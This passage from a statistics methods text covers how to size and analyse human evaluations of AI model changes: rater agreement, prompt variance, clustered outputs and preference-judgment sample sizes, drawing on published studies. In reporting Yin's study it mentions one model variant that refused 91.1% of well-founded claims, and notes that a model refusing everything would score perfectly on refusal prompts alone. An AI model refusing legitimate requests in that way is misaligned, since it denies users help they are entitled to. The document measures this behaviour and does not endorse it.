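For the average of *k* raters, the last two components are each divided by *k*. This version measures absolute agreement, so differences in rater severity count as error. It is the dependability coefficient with individual responses as the objects of measurement and raters as the only facet. A consistency version leaves out σ²(rater).

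### The Spearman–Brown formula

If R₁ is the reliability of one rater's scores, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average over *k* similar raters:

R_k = kR₁ / [1 + (k − 1)R₁]

*A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports intraclass correlations (ICCs) for one rater and for two. The single-rater ICC was between 0.53 and 0.57, depending on which group of qualities the raters were scoring. For 0.57, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a two-rater ICC of 2 × 0.57 / 1.57 = 0.73, which matches the value in the paper. With the same single-rater ICC of 0.57, reaching 0.90 would take seven raters.

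Seven raters per response would be worth the cost to someone who needs an accurate score for each consultation, perhaps to train a model on the scores. A researcher who only wants to know which of two systems is better may need far less agreement between raters.

### Why agreement is a poor guide to a comparison

The ICC describes how well raters distinguish individual responses, while a before-and-after study compares two averages. Ratings can be reliable for one purpose and unreliable for the other, as in these two invented studies. Each has 100 prompts, three raters and a gain of 0.4 points. In both, the variance between responses is 0.88 and σ²(cp) is 0.20.

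| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Severity, σ²(r) | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Condition × rater, σ²(cr) | 0 | 0.10 |
| Prompt × rater, σ²(pr) | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Residual, σ²(cpr,e) | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| ICC for one rater | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Standard error of the gain | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 95% interval for the gain | 0.20 to 0.60 | −0.12 to 0.92 |

The raters in study A agree poorly, mostly because some score more harshly than others and because they react differently to individual responses. The differences in harshness cancel when the two versions are compared, and the reactions to individual responses average out over 300 ratings of each version. The raters in study B agree on nearly everything except how much better the new model is. That disagreement hardly lowers the ICC, because it is small compared with the differences between responses, but it makes the study too imprecise to show an improvement.

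Li and colleagues provide a real case of modest agreement and a clear result. They compared an AI system with 17 practising audiologists on 58 simulated patients. Four audiologists served as raters without knowing which consultations came from the AI, and two of them scored each consultation. On a 5-point composite score, the AI did 1.35 points better on average. The individual raters' averages, for cases in which they scored both consultations, were as follows (the differences come from unrounded scores):

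| Rater | Cases | AI | Human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 4.81 | 3.62 | +1.19 |
| 2 | 30 | 4.01 | 3.37 | +0.64 |
| 3 | 26 | 4.77 | 2.43 | +2.34 |
| 4 | 31 | 3.74 | 2.37 | +1.38 |

Rater 4 scored both the AI and human consultations more than a point lower than Rater 1 did, but the two raters found a similar gap between AI and humans. Their disagreement therefore lowers the ICC but has little effect on the comparison. Raters 1 and 3 gave the AI almost the same average, but Rater 3 scored the humans 1.2 points lower, which affects the comparison directly. Rater 2 found a small gap, which may be partly because this rater tended to use less of the scale. The gap was nearly as large as Rater 1's relative to how much it varied from case to case (1.30 standard deviations against 1.37).

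The paper's 95% interval for the AI's advantage, 1.15 to 1.54, allows for new cases but treats the four raters as fixed. The four differences in the table have a mean of 1.39 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which gives a rough interval of about 0.26 to 2.5 for raters in general. Some of this spread arises because the raters scored different cases. The interval is above zero, so other audiologists would probably prefer the AI too, but the size of its advantage is much less certain than the published interval suggests. The agreement among the four raters is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if each rater were equally likely to lean either way, all four would lean the same way one time in eight.

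Better agreement could not have removed a bias that the raters shared. All four used the same 21-item scoring form that the developers had used to train the AI's consultation strategy, so they were looking for the behaviours it had learned to produce. Li and colleagues acknowledge this circularity.

### When raters disagree about which is better

The result is much more fragile when some raters favour one side and some the other. Armstrong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products*, tested SynthEx, which uses language models to plan how to make complicated molecules. Ten chemists scored 148 key steps, some from SynthEx and some from published human syntheses, without knowing the source. They gave 1,040 ratings, each covering feasibility, strategic value, elegance and overall quality.

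The researchers measured the difference with Cliff's delta, the probability that a random SynthEx step has a higher average score than a random human one, minus the probability of the reverse. They calculated its uncertainty by resampling the ten raters. They detected a difference only in strategic value, where the delta was −0.14 in favour of the human steps (95% interval −0.21 to −0.03). On each of the four qualities, at least one chemist's own scores gave a difference in the opposite direction from the pooled result.

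For strategic value, the standard deviation between the chemists' individual deltas was 1.47 times the pooled effect. If chemists' preferences follow a normal distribution with that spread, about one chemist in four and about 12% of three-person panels would favour SynthEx. The same calculation with the audiologists' figures gives fewer than one panel in a thousand favouring the humans. Both estimates are rough, because each rater saw a limited number of items and some of the spread is noise. They still show why three raters can be enough to detect a large, widely shared preference but far too few to detect a small, contested one.

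The chemists in this study barely agreed about the quality of individual steps (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.13 to 0.24). The comparison was still fairly precise. For feasibility, the interval ran from −0.09 to +0.08, which rules out a large difference in either direction.

Both studies also repeated the analysis with each rater removed in turn. The human steps kept their lead on strategic value every time, and so did the AI audiologist in its study. This shows that no single person produced the result, but it is a weaker test than resampling whole panels because the other raters stay the same, so it would miss a preference that several of them share. The preference for the human steps came almost entirely from one of the three research groups that supplied the chemists. That group's delta was −0.20, while the other two had +0.01 and +0.02. A study that recruited from only one group could have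 found either a clear human advantage or none.

### Differences between demographic groups

In safety evaluations, raters may differ by age, ethnicity or professional background. To study this, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. For one set of 350 conversations, they recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers across combinations of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. Every rater judged every conversation on 16 safety questions. A "yes" to any question meant the rater considered the conversation unsafe.

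Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 raters called conversations safe just over 60% of the time and unsafe 33%, and were unsure in the rest. They conclude that some demographic characteristics influence safety judgments more than others, and that a diverse panel disagrees much more.

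The group that agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, but White raters had the largest share choosing the most popular answer. That share has the same weakness as percent agreement, because it is high in any group that gives nearly everything the same label.

Specialists in trust and safety also labelled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. In 30% the specialists said unsafe and the majority said safe, while the reverse happened in 4%. Careless errors are unlikely to be so lopsided, so the specialists were probably applying a stricter standard. Majority voting may have widened the gap, since a conversation that 45% of the crowd considered unsafe could still be labelled safe.

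If the same group rates both versions of a model, its strictness largely cancels out of the comparison, but its view of what counts as an improvement still affects the result. Suppose half of a model's users would rate a change 0.6 points better and the other half 0.2 points worse. The average gain is 0.2, but a panel drawn only from the first half would report 0.6, and its members might agree closely. Researchers who expect such a split need raters from both groups, and should report each group's result as well as an average weighted by the groups' shares of users. DICES does not show how common these splits are, because it does not compare two versions of a model.

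Researchers disagree about whether differences between raters are noise or information. Many annotation projects treat them as noise and keep only the majority label. Aroyo and colleagues reject the assumption that safety has a single correct answer and describe the differences as diversity instead of bias. Kraus and Kroll argue that it depends on the task. If raters count how often a name appears in a document, disagreement means someone has made a mistake. When they identify sexist or political language, they have to draw on their own beliefs, and the spread of answers is part of what the study should measure. Kraus and Kroll also criticise the view that every answer to a subjective question is equally valid, because raters misread and lose concentration on those tasks too.

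Kraus and Kroll's position is the more workable one for safety ratings, and DICES fits it, since its creators discarded the work of 15% of their raters. Separating sincere disagreement from error remains difficult, and Aroyo and colleagues list it as an open problem. Asking raters to judge the same items again would help, because they should usually repeat a sincere judgment but not a slip. A consistent difference between groups is also unlikely to come from carelessness. Averaging out slips is harmless, but averaging can also hide a group's consistent objection, which a developer would want to know about.

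### How the rating procedure changes rater variance

The choice of scale can affect agreement even when nothing else changes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students score 150 items from six benchmarks, covering tasks such as detecting toxicity and judging summaries. Each student scored every item on three scales, with roughly a week or more between sessions on the same material. The instructions stayed the same and fractional scores were allowed throughout, so only the range of numbers changed. The paper gives the reliability of the whole panel, from which the Spearman–Brown formula, run backwards, gives the reliability of one rater:

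| Scale | ICC for the panel of 12 | Implied ICC for one rater |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.65 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.57 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.63 |

Relative to the variance between items, the error variance was 40% larger on the 0–10 scale than on the 0–5 scale. The scales look almost equivalent with 12 raters, but the difference would be noticeable in a small study.

This is not enough evidence to prefer 0–5 everywhere. Most of the drop came from the six men, whose panel ICC fell from 0.904 to 0.836, while the six women's barely changed. One or two unusual raters could explain that. For summaries, however, 0–100 was the most reliable scale and 0–5 the least. Pooling six very different tasks also makes raters look more reliable, because the items vary so much. For general chatbot answers alone, the 0–5 panel's ICC was 0.899, which implies about 0.43 for a single rater.

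Clear instructions reduce disagreement that comes from confusion. Kraus and Kroll recommend a pilot, practice rounds with feedback and short sessions. For a comparison, the most useful instructions settle questions on which the two versions differ, such as whether a polite refusal can count as helpful. Any such question left open adds to σ²(cr). But training has limits. The audiologists in Li and colleagues' study had an hour's orientation with three practice cases, and they still agreed only moderately.

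Instructions can also make raters agree more while making their ratings less valid. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers defined television violence so strictly that *America's Funniest Home Videos* fell into the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The raters agreed with one another, but few viewers would have agreed with that classification. If an evaluation relies on very detailed rules, its result applies to people following those rules and may not apply to users.

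If raters see each version in a separate batch, any drift in their strictness between batches changes the difference they report between versions. Raters drift by different amounts, which increases σ²(cr), and any drift they share biases the average. Shuffling the responses separately for each rater moves most of the drift into the residual, where it averages out. Armstrong and colleagues mixed the steps from both sources, and asked about elegance after the more objective qualities so that a general impression would not influence the other scores.

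Without blinding, raters may score the new model higher out of enthusiasm or lower out of scepticism. Expectations that differ between raters add to σ²(cr), while expectations that everyone shares bias the result without reducing agreement. Removing the models' names may not be enough if raters can recognise a model's style. Armstrong and colleagues found that a statistical classifier could not identify a step's source from its scores, but the chemists might have recognised the source and scored it fairly anyway. Asking raters to guess the source would be a more direct check. Neither the chemistry study nor the audiologist study included an unblinded group, so neither shows how much blinding changed the ratings.

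### Adjusting for severity

When raters have scored different responses, severity no longer cancels, and a statistical model can try to remove it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use the many-facet Rasch model, which belongs to the same family as the log-odds models described earlier. It predicts how likely a rater is to give a score of *k* instead of *k* − 1:

log[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

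θ is the quality of the response, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, ρ is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the rater's own threshold between the two scores.

In the OpenAI data, 15 raters scored summaries produced by 19 methods. The T5 model had the highest raw average among the AI systems. Adjusting for differences between raters moved two models trained on human feedback above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the change to raters who were unusually severe or kept their scores near the middle of the scale.

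The new ranking is weak evidence that the old one was wrong. The researchers could not estimate a model that included the summarisation method as a facet, so they fitted a separate model for each method. Each fit needs an arbitrary zero point, so scores from separate fits are comparable only if something ties them to a common scale. The paper describes no such link, and it presents the analysis as a proof of concept.

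Even a well-specified statistical model can adjust for differences between raters only if they rated some of the same responses. Suppose one rater gives the old version an average of 3.9 and another gives the new version 3.6. If the second rater scored 0.6 points lower on 20 responses that both rated, the adjusted average for the new version is 4.2, and an apparent loss of 0.3 becomes a gain of 0.3. But if the gap between the two raters varies from response to response with a standard deviation of 1.1, the 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.25. The adjustment removes a bias but adds uncertainty nearly as large as the estimated gain. Without shared responses, there is no way to tell from the ratings whether the new version scored lower because it is worse or because its rater is harsher.

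A severity term also does not correct for raters who favour one version, and the model cannot be used to establish which rater is right. Rater 3 in the audiologist study was a native Chinese speaker who scored only Chinese consultations. Li and colleagues could not tell whether this rater was too hard on the human audiologists or noticed faults that the others missed. If the faults were real, adjusting the scores towards the other raters' would have made them less accurate.

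## Differences between prompts

An alignment change rarely helps equally on every prompt. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests might improve its answers about weapons but make its answers about medication less useful. A study with few prompts can therefore find a gain that it would not have found with other prompts, even if its raters agree perfectly.

The condition × prompt variance, σ²(cp), measures how much the effect of the change varies from prompt to prompt. It was 0.20 in the invented example, where the average gain was 0.4 points. The variance of the gain across prompts is twice σ²(cp), or 0.40, which gives a standard deviation of 0.63 points. If the gains follow a normal distribution, the new version does worse on about 26% of prompts. About 8% of random sets of five prompts would show an average loss, and 10% would show an average gain of more than 0.76 points, nearly twice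 the true average.

### Why extra raters cannot help

Recall that the variance of the average gain is

Var(difference) = 2[σ²(cp)/n_p + σ²(cr)/n_r + σ²(cpr,e)/(n_p·n_r)]

The number of raters, n_r, appears only in the second and third terms. Neither term can be negative, so for any number of raters

Var(difference) ≥ 2σ²(cp)/n_p

As the number of raters grows, the variance approaches this limit but never falls below it. Only more prompts can lower the limit.

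With eight prompts and the other components from the invented example, the standard error is 0.35 with three raters, 0.27 with ten and 0.23 with 100. Even with unlimited raters, it would be 0.22, and an observed gain of 0.4 would have a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.84.

Adding raters makes false positives more likely if the researchers treat all the ratings as independent. Suppose the change makes no difference on average. With eight prompts and ten raters, they would find a significant difference about 32% of the time instead of 5%. With 100 raters, they would find one 71% of the time. The additional ratings shrink the reported standard error, but they don't reduce the error from sampling only eight prompts.

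### From words to prompts

Psychologists ran into this problem with words. Suppose a researcher tests whether people remember nouns better than verbs, using 20 of each, and averages each participant's results over the words. If the chosen nouns happen to be memorable, most participants will do better on them, and adding participants will make this chance difference look more certain. Herbert Clark named this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973, building on earlier work by Coleman. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) explain that researchers usually have to treat words and sentences as a sample because there are far too many possible ones to list. The same is true of the messages people might send to a chatbot.

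The error can be large. In simulations by Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, the usual tests produced at least ten times the intended rate of false positives in extreme cases. But the corrected tests available at the time were very conservative when the items or the participants' reactions varied little. Wells and Windschitl (1999) extended the argument beyond language to any category whose members may differ. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, proposed mixed models as a general solution because they can treat participants and stimuli as random at once.

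A better analysis does not make up for having too few stimuli. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) shows that with too few stimuli, statistical power levels off below 100% however many people take part. In one of its examples, the effect is half a standard deviation, each condition has its own stimuli, and the stimuli account for 30% of the variance. Those settings imply that power cannot exceed about 19% with eight stimuli, or about 70% with 32.

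Comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts is easier because the difficulty of the prompts cancels out, but the number of prompts still limits statistical power. If the true gain in the invented example is 0.4 points, the chance of detecting it is at most about one in three with eight prompts, or about three in four with 20.

Some psychologists, including Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, thought that researchers were applying Clark's argument too widely. According to Schuurman's (2011) summary, they argued that an ordinary test across participants is enough because researchers do not always choose items at random and careful matching between conditions removes most of the bias. This is a good reply if the items differ only in difficulty, but it does not work if the treatment has different effects on different items.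 Giving both versions of a model identical prompts is the closest matching possible, but it does not reduce σ²(cp).

### Prompt sets that are fixed on purpose

Prompts can also be a fixed facet, in which case differences between them don't count as error. This applies when a company tests every release on the same 50 prompts, and it would apply if a regulator listed the exact requests that a model must refuse.

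Fixed prompts also narrow the claim. Wolsiefer, writing about psychological tests of implicit attitudes, explains that results from fixed stimuli generalize to new participants only if those participants see exactly the same stimuli. Likewise, a developer with 50 fixed prompts can conclude that new raters would prefer the new version's responses to those 50, but the result doesn't show whether users would prefer its responses to their own messages.

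Fixed sets also become less informative with use. If developers test every adjustment on the same prompts and keep those that score well, they select changes that suit those prompts. The gain on the set will tend to overstate the gain on other prompts. It seems sensible to keep a fixed set for spotting deterioration between releases, and to draw fresh prompts before claiming a general improvement.

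### Repeated responses to one prompt

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the variation between runs of the same model from differences between prompts. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen population. If a model answers each of *n* questions *K* times, its average score has the variance

Var(mean) = [Var(x) + E(σᵢ²)/K] / n

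Here Var(x) is the variance in the model's expected score across questions, and E(σᵢ²) is the average variance in score across repeated answers to the same question. More answers per question reduce only the second term.

One of Miller's examples compares two models on 198 questions. With one answer per question, the smallest difference the test can detect with 80% power is 13.2 percentage points, and ten answers per question lower it to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

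Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its output varies. At temperature zero, a model with a 70% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly always gets it right, and one with a 30% chance always gets it wrong. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single answer is 1/4 either way, but at temperature zero, asking the same question repeatedly can no longer reduce it.

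In a human evaluation, every additional response must also be rated. Suppose that 0.08 of the 0.20 in σ²(cp) is variation between runs and the rest is real variation between prompts. Collecting a second response to each prompt would cut this component's contribution to the error by 20%, whereas doubling the number of prompts would halve it. Repeated responses are more useful when the prompts are fixed, because only the variation between runs then counts as error. Separating the two kinds of variation requires more than one response per prompt.

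### Forty outputs from eight templates

Repeated responses cause more serious problems when researchers count them as separate prompts. In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, Yin (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to notice when evidence does not support a claim, for instance because a survey ignores the people who did not reply. The test prompts told the model to act on a flawed analysis without inviting it to evaluate the analysis first. The original model correctly refused in 10 of 40 rated outputs, and the trained model did so in all 40.

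The two raters in Yin's study were sessions with AI models, not people. They agreed on all 160 outputs from the four versions of the model, but each version's 40 outputs were repeated answers to only eight task templates. Yin's 95% intervals are 14% to 40% for the original model and 91% to 100% for the trained one. Yin acknowledges that these intervals treat the outputs as independent and ignore the clustering by template.

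The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average. With *m* outputs in each cluster, it is

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two outputs from the same cluster. If Yin's rated outputs were spread evenly over the templates, *m* is 5. The paper does not report ρ. If it is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and the standard error is √3, or about 1.7, times as large as for independent outputs. The 40 outputs then carry as much information as 13 independent ones. Recalculating the intervals with the effective number of outputs gives:

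| ρ | Design effect | Effective outputs | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 14–40% | 91–100% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 13 | 9–52% | 78–100% |
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 7–59% | 68–100% |

Even in the worst case, where each template always produces the same result, the intervals do not overlap. A simpler check leads to the same conclusion. With five rated outputs per template, the original model's ten correct refusals could have accounted for every output from at most two templates, so at least six templates must have improved and none can have got worse. If each of the six were equally likely to improve or get worse, all six would change in the same direction only 3% of the time.

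Yin's result remains significant because the effect is very large. A smaller rise, from 25% to 55%, would have been clearly significant with 40 independent outputs (P ≈ 0.004), but not with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 between outputs (P ≈ 0.10).

Researchers who have the individual scores do not need to guess ρ. They can use the clustered standard error, for which Miller gives the formula

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

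The sum runs over every pair of scores within each cluster *c*. If two outputs from the same template both score above the average s̄, or both below it, the product of their deviations from s̄ is positive and the standard error grows. To compare two versions, researchers apply the same formula to the differences in score.

The correction can be large on real data. Miller applied it to results from MGSM, a test of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, so the design effect was about 3.5 and ρ about 0.28. The 2,500 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

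Eight clusters are too few for this formula to be reliable. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests with clustered questions and found that even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate had the right coverage at every sample size. In the extreme case of Yin's trained model, all 40 outputs were correct, so every deviation from the average is zero and the clustered standard error would be zero too.

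### Evidence from essay exams

Educational researchers have long measured how much a person's score depends on the prompt. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, 30 students of Chinese each responded to two story prompts and two email prompts, and two human raters scored every response. The generalizability coefficient of 0.81 mentioned earlier is for this design. A single rater would need at least four prompts per type to reach the study's target of 0.80. The published variance components imply that with one prompt per type, the coefficient would reach only 0.78 even with unlimited raters.

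Reliability looked much higher when measured only by agreement between raters. For one rater and one fixed prompt, it was 0.75 for stories and 0.85 for emails. Treating the prompts as a sample of possible prompts lowered it to 0.57 and 0.54. Two raters could agree about the quality of an email even though it was a poor predictor of how well the student would write the next one.

That warning also applies to AI evaluations, since raters can agree on every response in a set that is too small. The figure of four prompts does not apply, because a coefficient for 30 students is a poor guide to the precision of a difference between two versions. The variance between prompts reflects uneven skills for students, whereas for an alignment change it depends on which behaviour the developers were trying to alter. Even within this exam, the student × prompt variance was about three times as large for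 emails as for stories (0.297 against 0.093), so researchers should be careful about using a variance component estimated on a different kind of prompt.

### Which prompts the set represents

The formulas assume that the prompts are a random sample from some population. In safety evaluations, researchers often choose prompts because they are difficult, which makes that population harder to define.

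Choosing prompts on which the old model failed creates a bias in favour of the new one. Suppose two versions each fail on 10% of prompts, but on different ones. On a set made up of the old version's failures, the new version will look perfect, even though both fail equally often overall. Chance adds to the bias. If a model fails 20% of the time on every prompt, it will succeed on about 80% of its earlier failures when it answers them again, without any change to the model. Running the old version again removes the effect of chance, but the prompts still target the old version's weaknesses. Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing prompts without looking at either version's responses. If they need adversarial prompts, they should attack both versions equally hard.

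Red-teamers deliberately try to provoke harmful responses, and their prompts represent what they could find with the methods and time they had. One person's prompts probably rely on similar tricks, so they form a cluster. If five people write 20 prompts each and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, and the 100 prompts give about as much information as 21 independent ones. Support for a claim about other attackers therefore depends on both how many people wrote the prompts and how many prompts they wrote.

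Using a narrower range of prompts makes a study more precise but limits how widely its conclusion applies. Judd and colleagues give the example of psychologists who edit facial hair and other distinctive features out of photographs of faces. The faces then vary less, which increases statistical power, but the results may not hold for unedited faces. Similarly, a set of short, polite requests in English could give a precise estimate that does not apply to long conversations or other languages.

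A safety change may also need testing on prompts where the model should do the opposite. Yin included 281 well-founded claims, which the model should have accepted. According to an automatic judge, the original model refused 8.9% of them and the trained model 1.1%. A third version, trained on mismatched answers, refused 91.1%. Without this second set, a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. But 276 of the 281 claims resembled the training data, and the eight flawed-evidence templates came from the same task families as the training prompts. The study therefore provides little evidence about how the model would handle unfamiliar kinds of faulty reasoning.

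When a change has opposite effects on two kinds of prompt, the overall average depends on the proportion of each. Suppose a new version scores 0.8 points higher on attacks and 0.1 points lower on ordinary requests. Its average rises by 0.35 points on a test set with equal numbers of each, but falls by about 0.09 points in actual use if only 1% of real messages are attacks. Even the real-world average is not enough to decide whether to release the model, since one dangerous answer can matter more than many slightly less helpful ones. Developers need a separate estimate for each kind of prompt, based on enough prompts to be informative by itself.

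## How large a study must be

The right size for a human evaluation depends on the decision that rests on it. A developer choosing between two drafts of a training method can afford more mistakes than one about to release a model to the public. A claim is decision-grade if its error rates, smallest effect of interest and scope are good enough to act on. Researchers can only judge this if they make four choices before collecting any ratings:

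- the smallest effect that matters, such as a gain of 0.3 points
- the false-positive rate they will tolerate, which is the chance of a significant result when there is no true difference
- the power they want if the true effect is the smallest one that matters
- the prompts and raters to which the claim should extend

The smallest effect that matters is the smallest one that would change the researchers' decision, not the one they hope for. For instance, a smaller gain might not justify the cost of switching models. The tolerated false-positive rate is usually 5%, but it applies to each test separately, so a developer who independently tests ten useless adjustments has a 40% chance of at least one significant result. Power matters most when a study is meant to detect harm, because at 80% power it will miss one in five deteriorations of the size it was designed to detect.

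The choice of prompts and raters determines which variance components belong in the standard error. The other three choices determine how small the standard error has to be. With a 5% false-positive rate, a result is significant if the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is Δ, 90% of studies will produce an estimate above Δ − 1.28 standard errors. For 90% power, this value has to equal 1.96 standard errors, so

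SE = Δ / (1.96 + 1.28) = Δ / 3.24

For 80% power, the divisor is 2.80. The invented study with 20 prompts and three raters had a standard error of 0.26, so it could reliably detect only gains of about 0.86 points or more, which is very large on a 1-to-5 scale.

### Preference judgments

When raters choose between two responses, the effect is the preference margin δ. If they have no preference on average, each judgment has a variance of 1/4, and *n* independent judgments give a standard error of 1/(2√n). Setting this equal to δ/3.24 gives

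n = 3.24² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63 / δ²

| Share preferring the new model | Margin δ | Judgments for 90% power | Judgments for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.05 | 1,051 | 785 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 | 196 |
| 65% | 0.15 | 117 | 87 |

Halving the margin requires four times as many judgments. The formula assumes that the judgments are independent, which in practice means using a new prompt and a new rater for each one. It also counts only decisive judgments, so researchers must collect extra to allow for ties.

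Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses this formula to ask which real comparisons had enough judgments. The main data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter their own prompts and vote between two models' responses, and MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of curated prompts. Lee's sample includes 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive judgments on Arena and 15 pairs on MT-Bench:

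| | Arena margin | Judgments needed | MT-Bench margin | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median pair | 0.321 | 26 | 0.285 | 32 |
| 25th percentile | 0.190 | 73 | 0.187 | 75 |
| 10th percentile | 0.082 | 395 | 0.047 | 1,175 |

On Arena, 6 of the 34 pairs (17.6%) had a margin of 0.10 or less. Their median margin was 0.072, which takes 506 judgments to detect. Ties were also more common among these pairs, with a median rate of 21% compared with 11% overall.

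In the median Arena pair, one model won 82% of the time, which a few dozen judgments would detect. The table therefore does not support the statement in Lee's abstract that most comparisons have small margins. Lee notes a selection effect in which pairs with a clear winner tended to attract more votes. The close pairs are probably a better guide to alignment changes, since two versions of the same model are likely to be more alike than two models from different companies.

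### Lee's information budget

Lee also asks whether a better choice of prompts could reduce the number of judgments needed. Lee measures the information in each judgment by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how easily data can distinguish one probability from another. For a margin δ of up to 1/4, the divergence from an even split lies between 2δ² and 2.25δ². The information budget K is the sum of these divergences over all judgments. Lee proves that for any test, the false-positive rate and the chance of missing the difference add up to at least ½e^(−K).

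With a 5% false-positive rate and 90% power, the two error rates sum to 0.15, so the total information K must be at least 1.2. At a 55% win rate, each judgment contributes about 0.005, so no test can achieve these error rates with fewer than about 240 independent judgments. The usual test needs 1,051. As Lee says, the theory justifies the 1/δ² scaling but not the constant 2.63.

When prompts fall into types, such as coding and medical questions, the safest policy is to sample each type in proportion to its share of the prompts. Concentrating on the types where the models differ most could save judgments, but researchers don't know in advance which types those are. In the worst case, the difference lies in the type that received the fewest judgments relative to its share. Lee proves that no other policy can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

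A two-stage design can help if the difference is concentrated in a few types. Researchers first collect a few judgments of every type, then use the rest of the budget on the types with the largest estimated margins. When Lee tested this design by replaying existing votes, average power rose only from 6.7% to 8.1% on MT-Bench and did not rise on Arena.

The two-stage design also changes what the study measures. The information budget adds up squared margins, so it counts prompts where the new model loses as well as prompts where it wins. A model that wins 60% of judgments on half the prompts and 40% on the other half has the same budget as one that wins 60% on every prompt, although only the second is better on average. Concentrating on some prompt types can show that two models differ, but the win rate on those types is not the win rate across all prompts.

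Lee argues that curated benchmarks make differences easier to detect because their prompts produce more consistent preferences. For pairs of models that appeared on both Arena and MT-Bench, the variance in win rates between prompts was about 1.5 times as large on Arena (a median of 0.102 against 0.066). This is weak evidence for the argument because over 99.9% of Arena prompts appeared only once for a given pair of models, so their win rates were either 0 or 1. Arena's variance therefore includes all the noise in a single judgment, while MT-Bench's does not. Adding MT-Bench's separately estimated noise of 0.015 to its variance reduces the ratio to about 1.3. The margins in the table above are also no larger on MT-Bench, although differences looked easier to detect there in a separate comparison at equal numbers of judgments.

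A pilot study is not a reliable way to choose the sample size. Lee suggests estimating the margin from 30 to 100 judgments and putting it into the formula. In Lee's example, a 56% win rate in 50 judgments implies a study of 731 judgments, but the 95% interval for that margin runs from −0.08 to 0.20. If the true margin were 0.20, 67 judgments would be enough, and if it were zero, no sample would be large enough. It is better to put the smallest margin that matters into the formula and use the pilot to estimate variances and find problems with the instructions.

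### What independence assumes

Lee checked for correlation between judgments of the same prompt and found almost none. Nearly every prompt appeared only once, so this result was inevitable, and the check did not measure correlation between judgments by the same rater. The paper also calculates the effect of treating all the judgments as one correlated cluster. In that case, if the correlation is only 0.001, no number of judgments can detect a 55% win rate with 90% power.

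In the invented preference study described earlier, the variance between raters was 0.01. With three raters, the standard error cannot fall below √(0.01/3) = 0.058, however many prompts they judge, so the study could reliably detect only a win rate of about 69% or more.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real datasets to measure how ignoring reused raters changes the number of ratings a study appears to need. They simulated two models, one that matched the human ratings and one with 30% of its answers replaced at random. In one dataset of toxic comment ratings, the same people rated each batch of 20. When the analysis ignored the batches, 500 ratings were enough to find a significant difference in accuracy. When it kept the batches together, 2,500 were needed. The factor of five is approximate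 because the researchers tried only a few sample sizes, and for other measures the increase was twofold. Still, a formula that assumes independent ratings can make a study much too small.

### Rating scales

For ratings, a D-study gives the standard error of each possible design. The invented variance components were σ²(cp) = 0.20 for condition × prompt, σ²(cr) = 0.05 for condition × rater and σ²(cpr,e) = 0.50 for the residual. If the smallest gain that matters is 0.3 points, the standard error must be at most 0.3/3.24 = 0.093, so the variance of the estimated gain must be at most 0.0086.

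In the simplest design, each prompt has its own rater, who scores both versions' responses. Every paired difference then brings a new prompt and a new rater, so all three components shrink together:

Var(difference) = 2(0.20 + 0.05 + 0.50) / n_p = 1.5 / n_p

This reaches 0.0086 at about 175 prompts. In a crossed design, where the same raters judge every prompt, the condition × rater variance shrinks only with the number of raters:

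| Design | Paired judgments | Standard error | Power for a gain of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 prompts × 3 raters | 60 | 0.265 | 21% |
| 150 prompts × 3 raters | 450 | 0.196 | 34% |
| 1,000 prompts × 3 raters | 3,000 | 0.185 | 37% |
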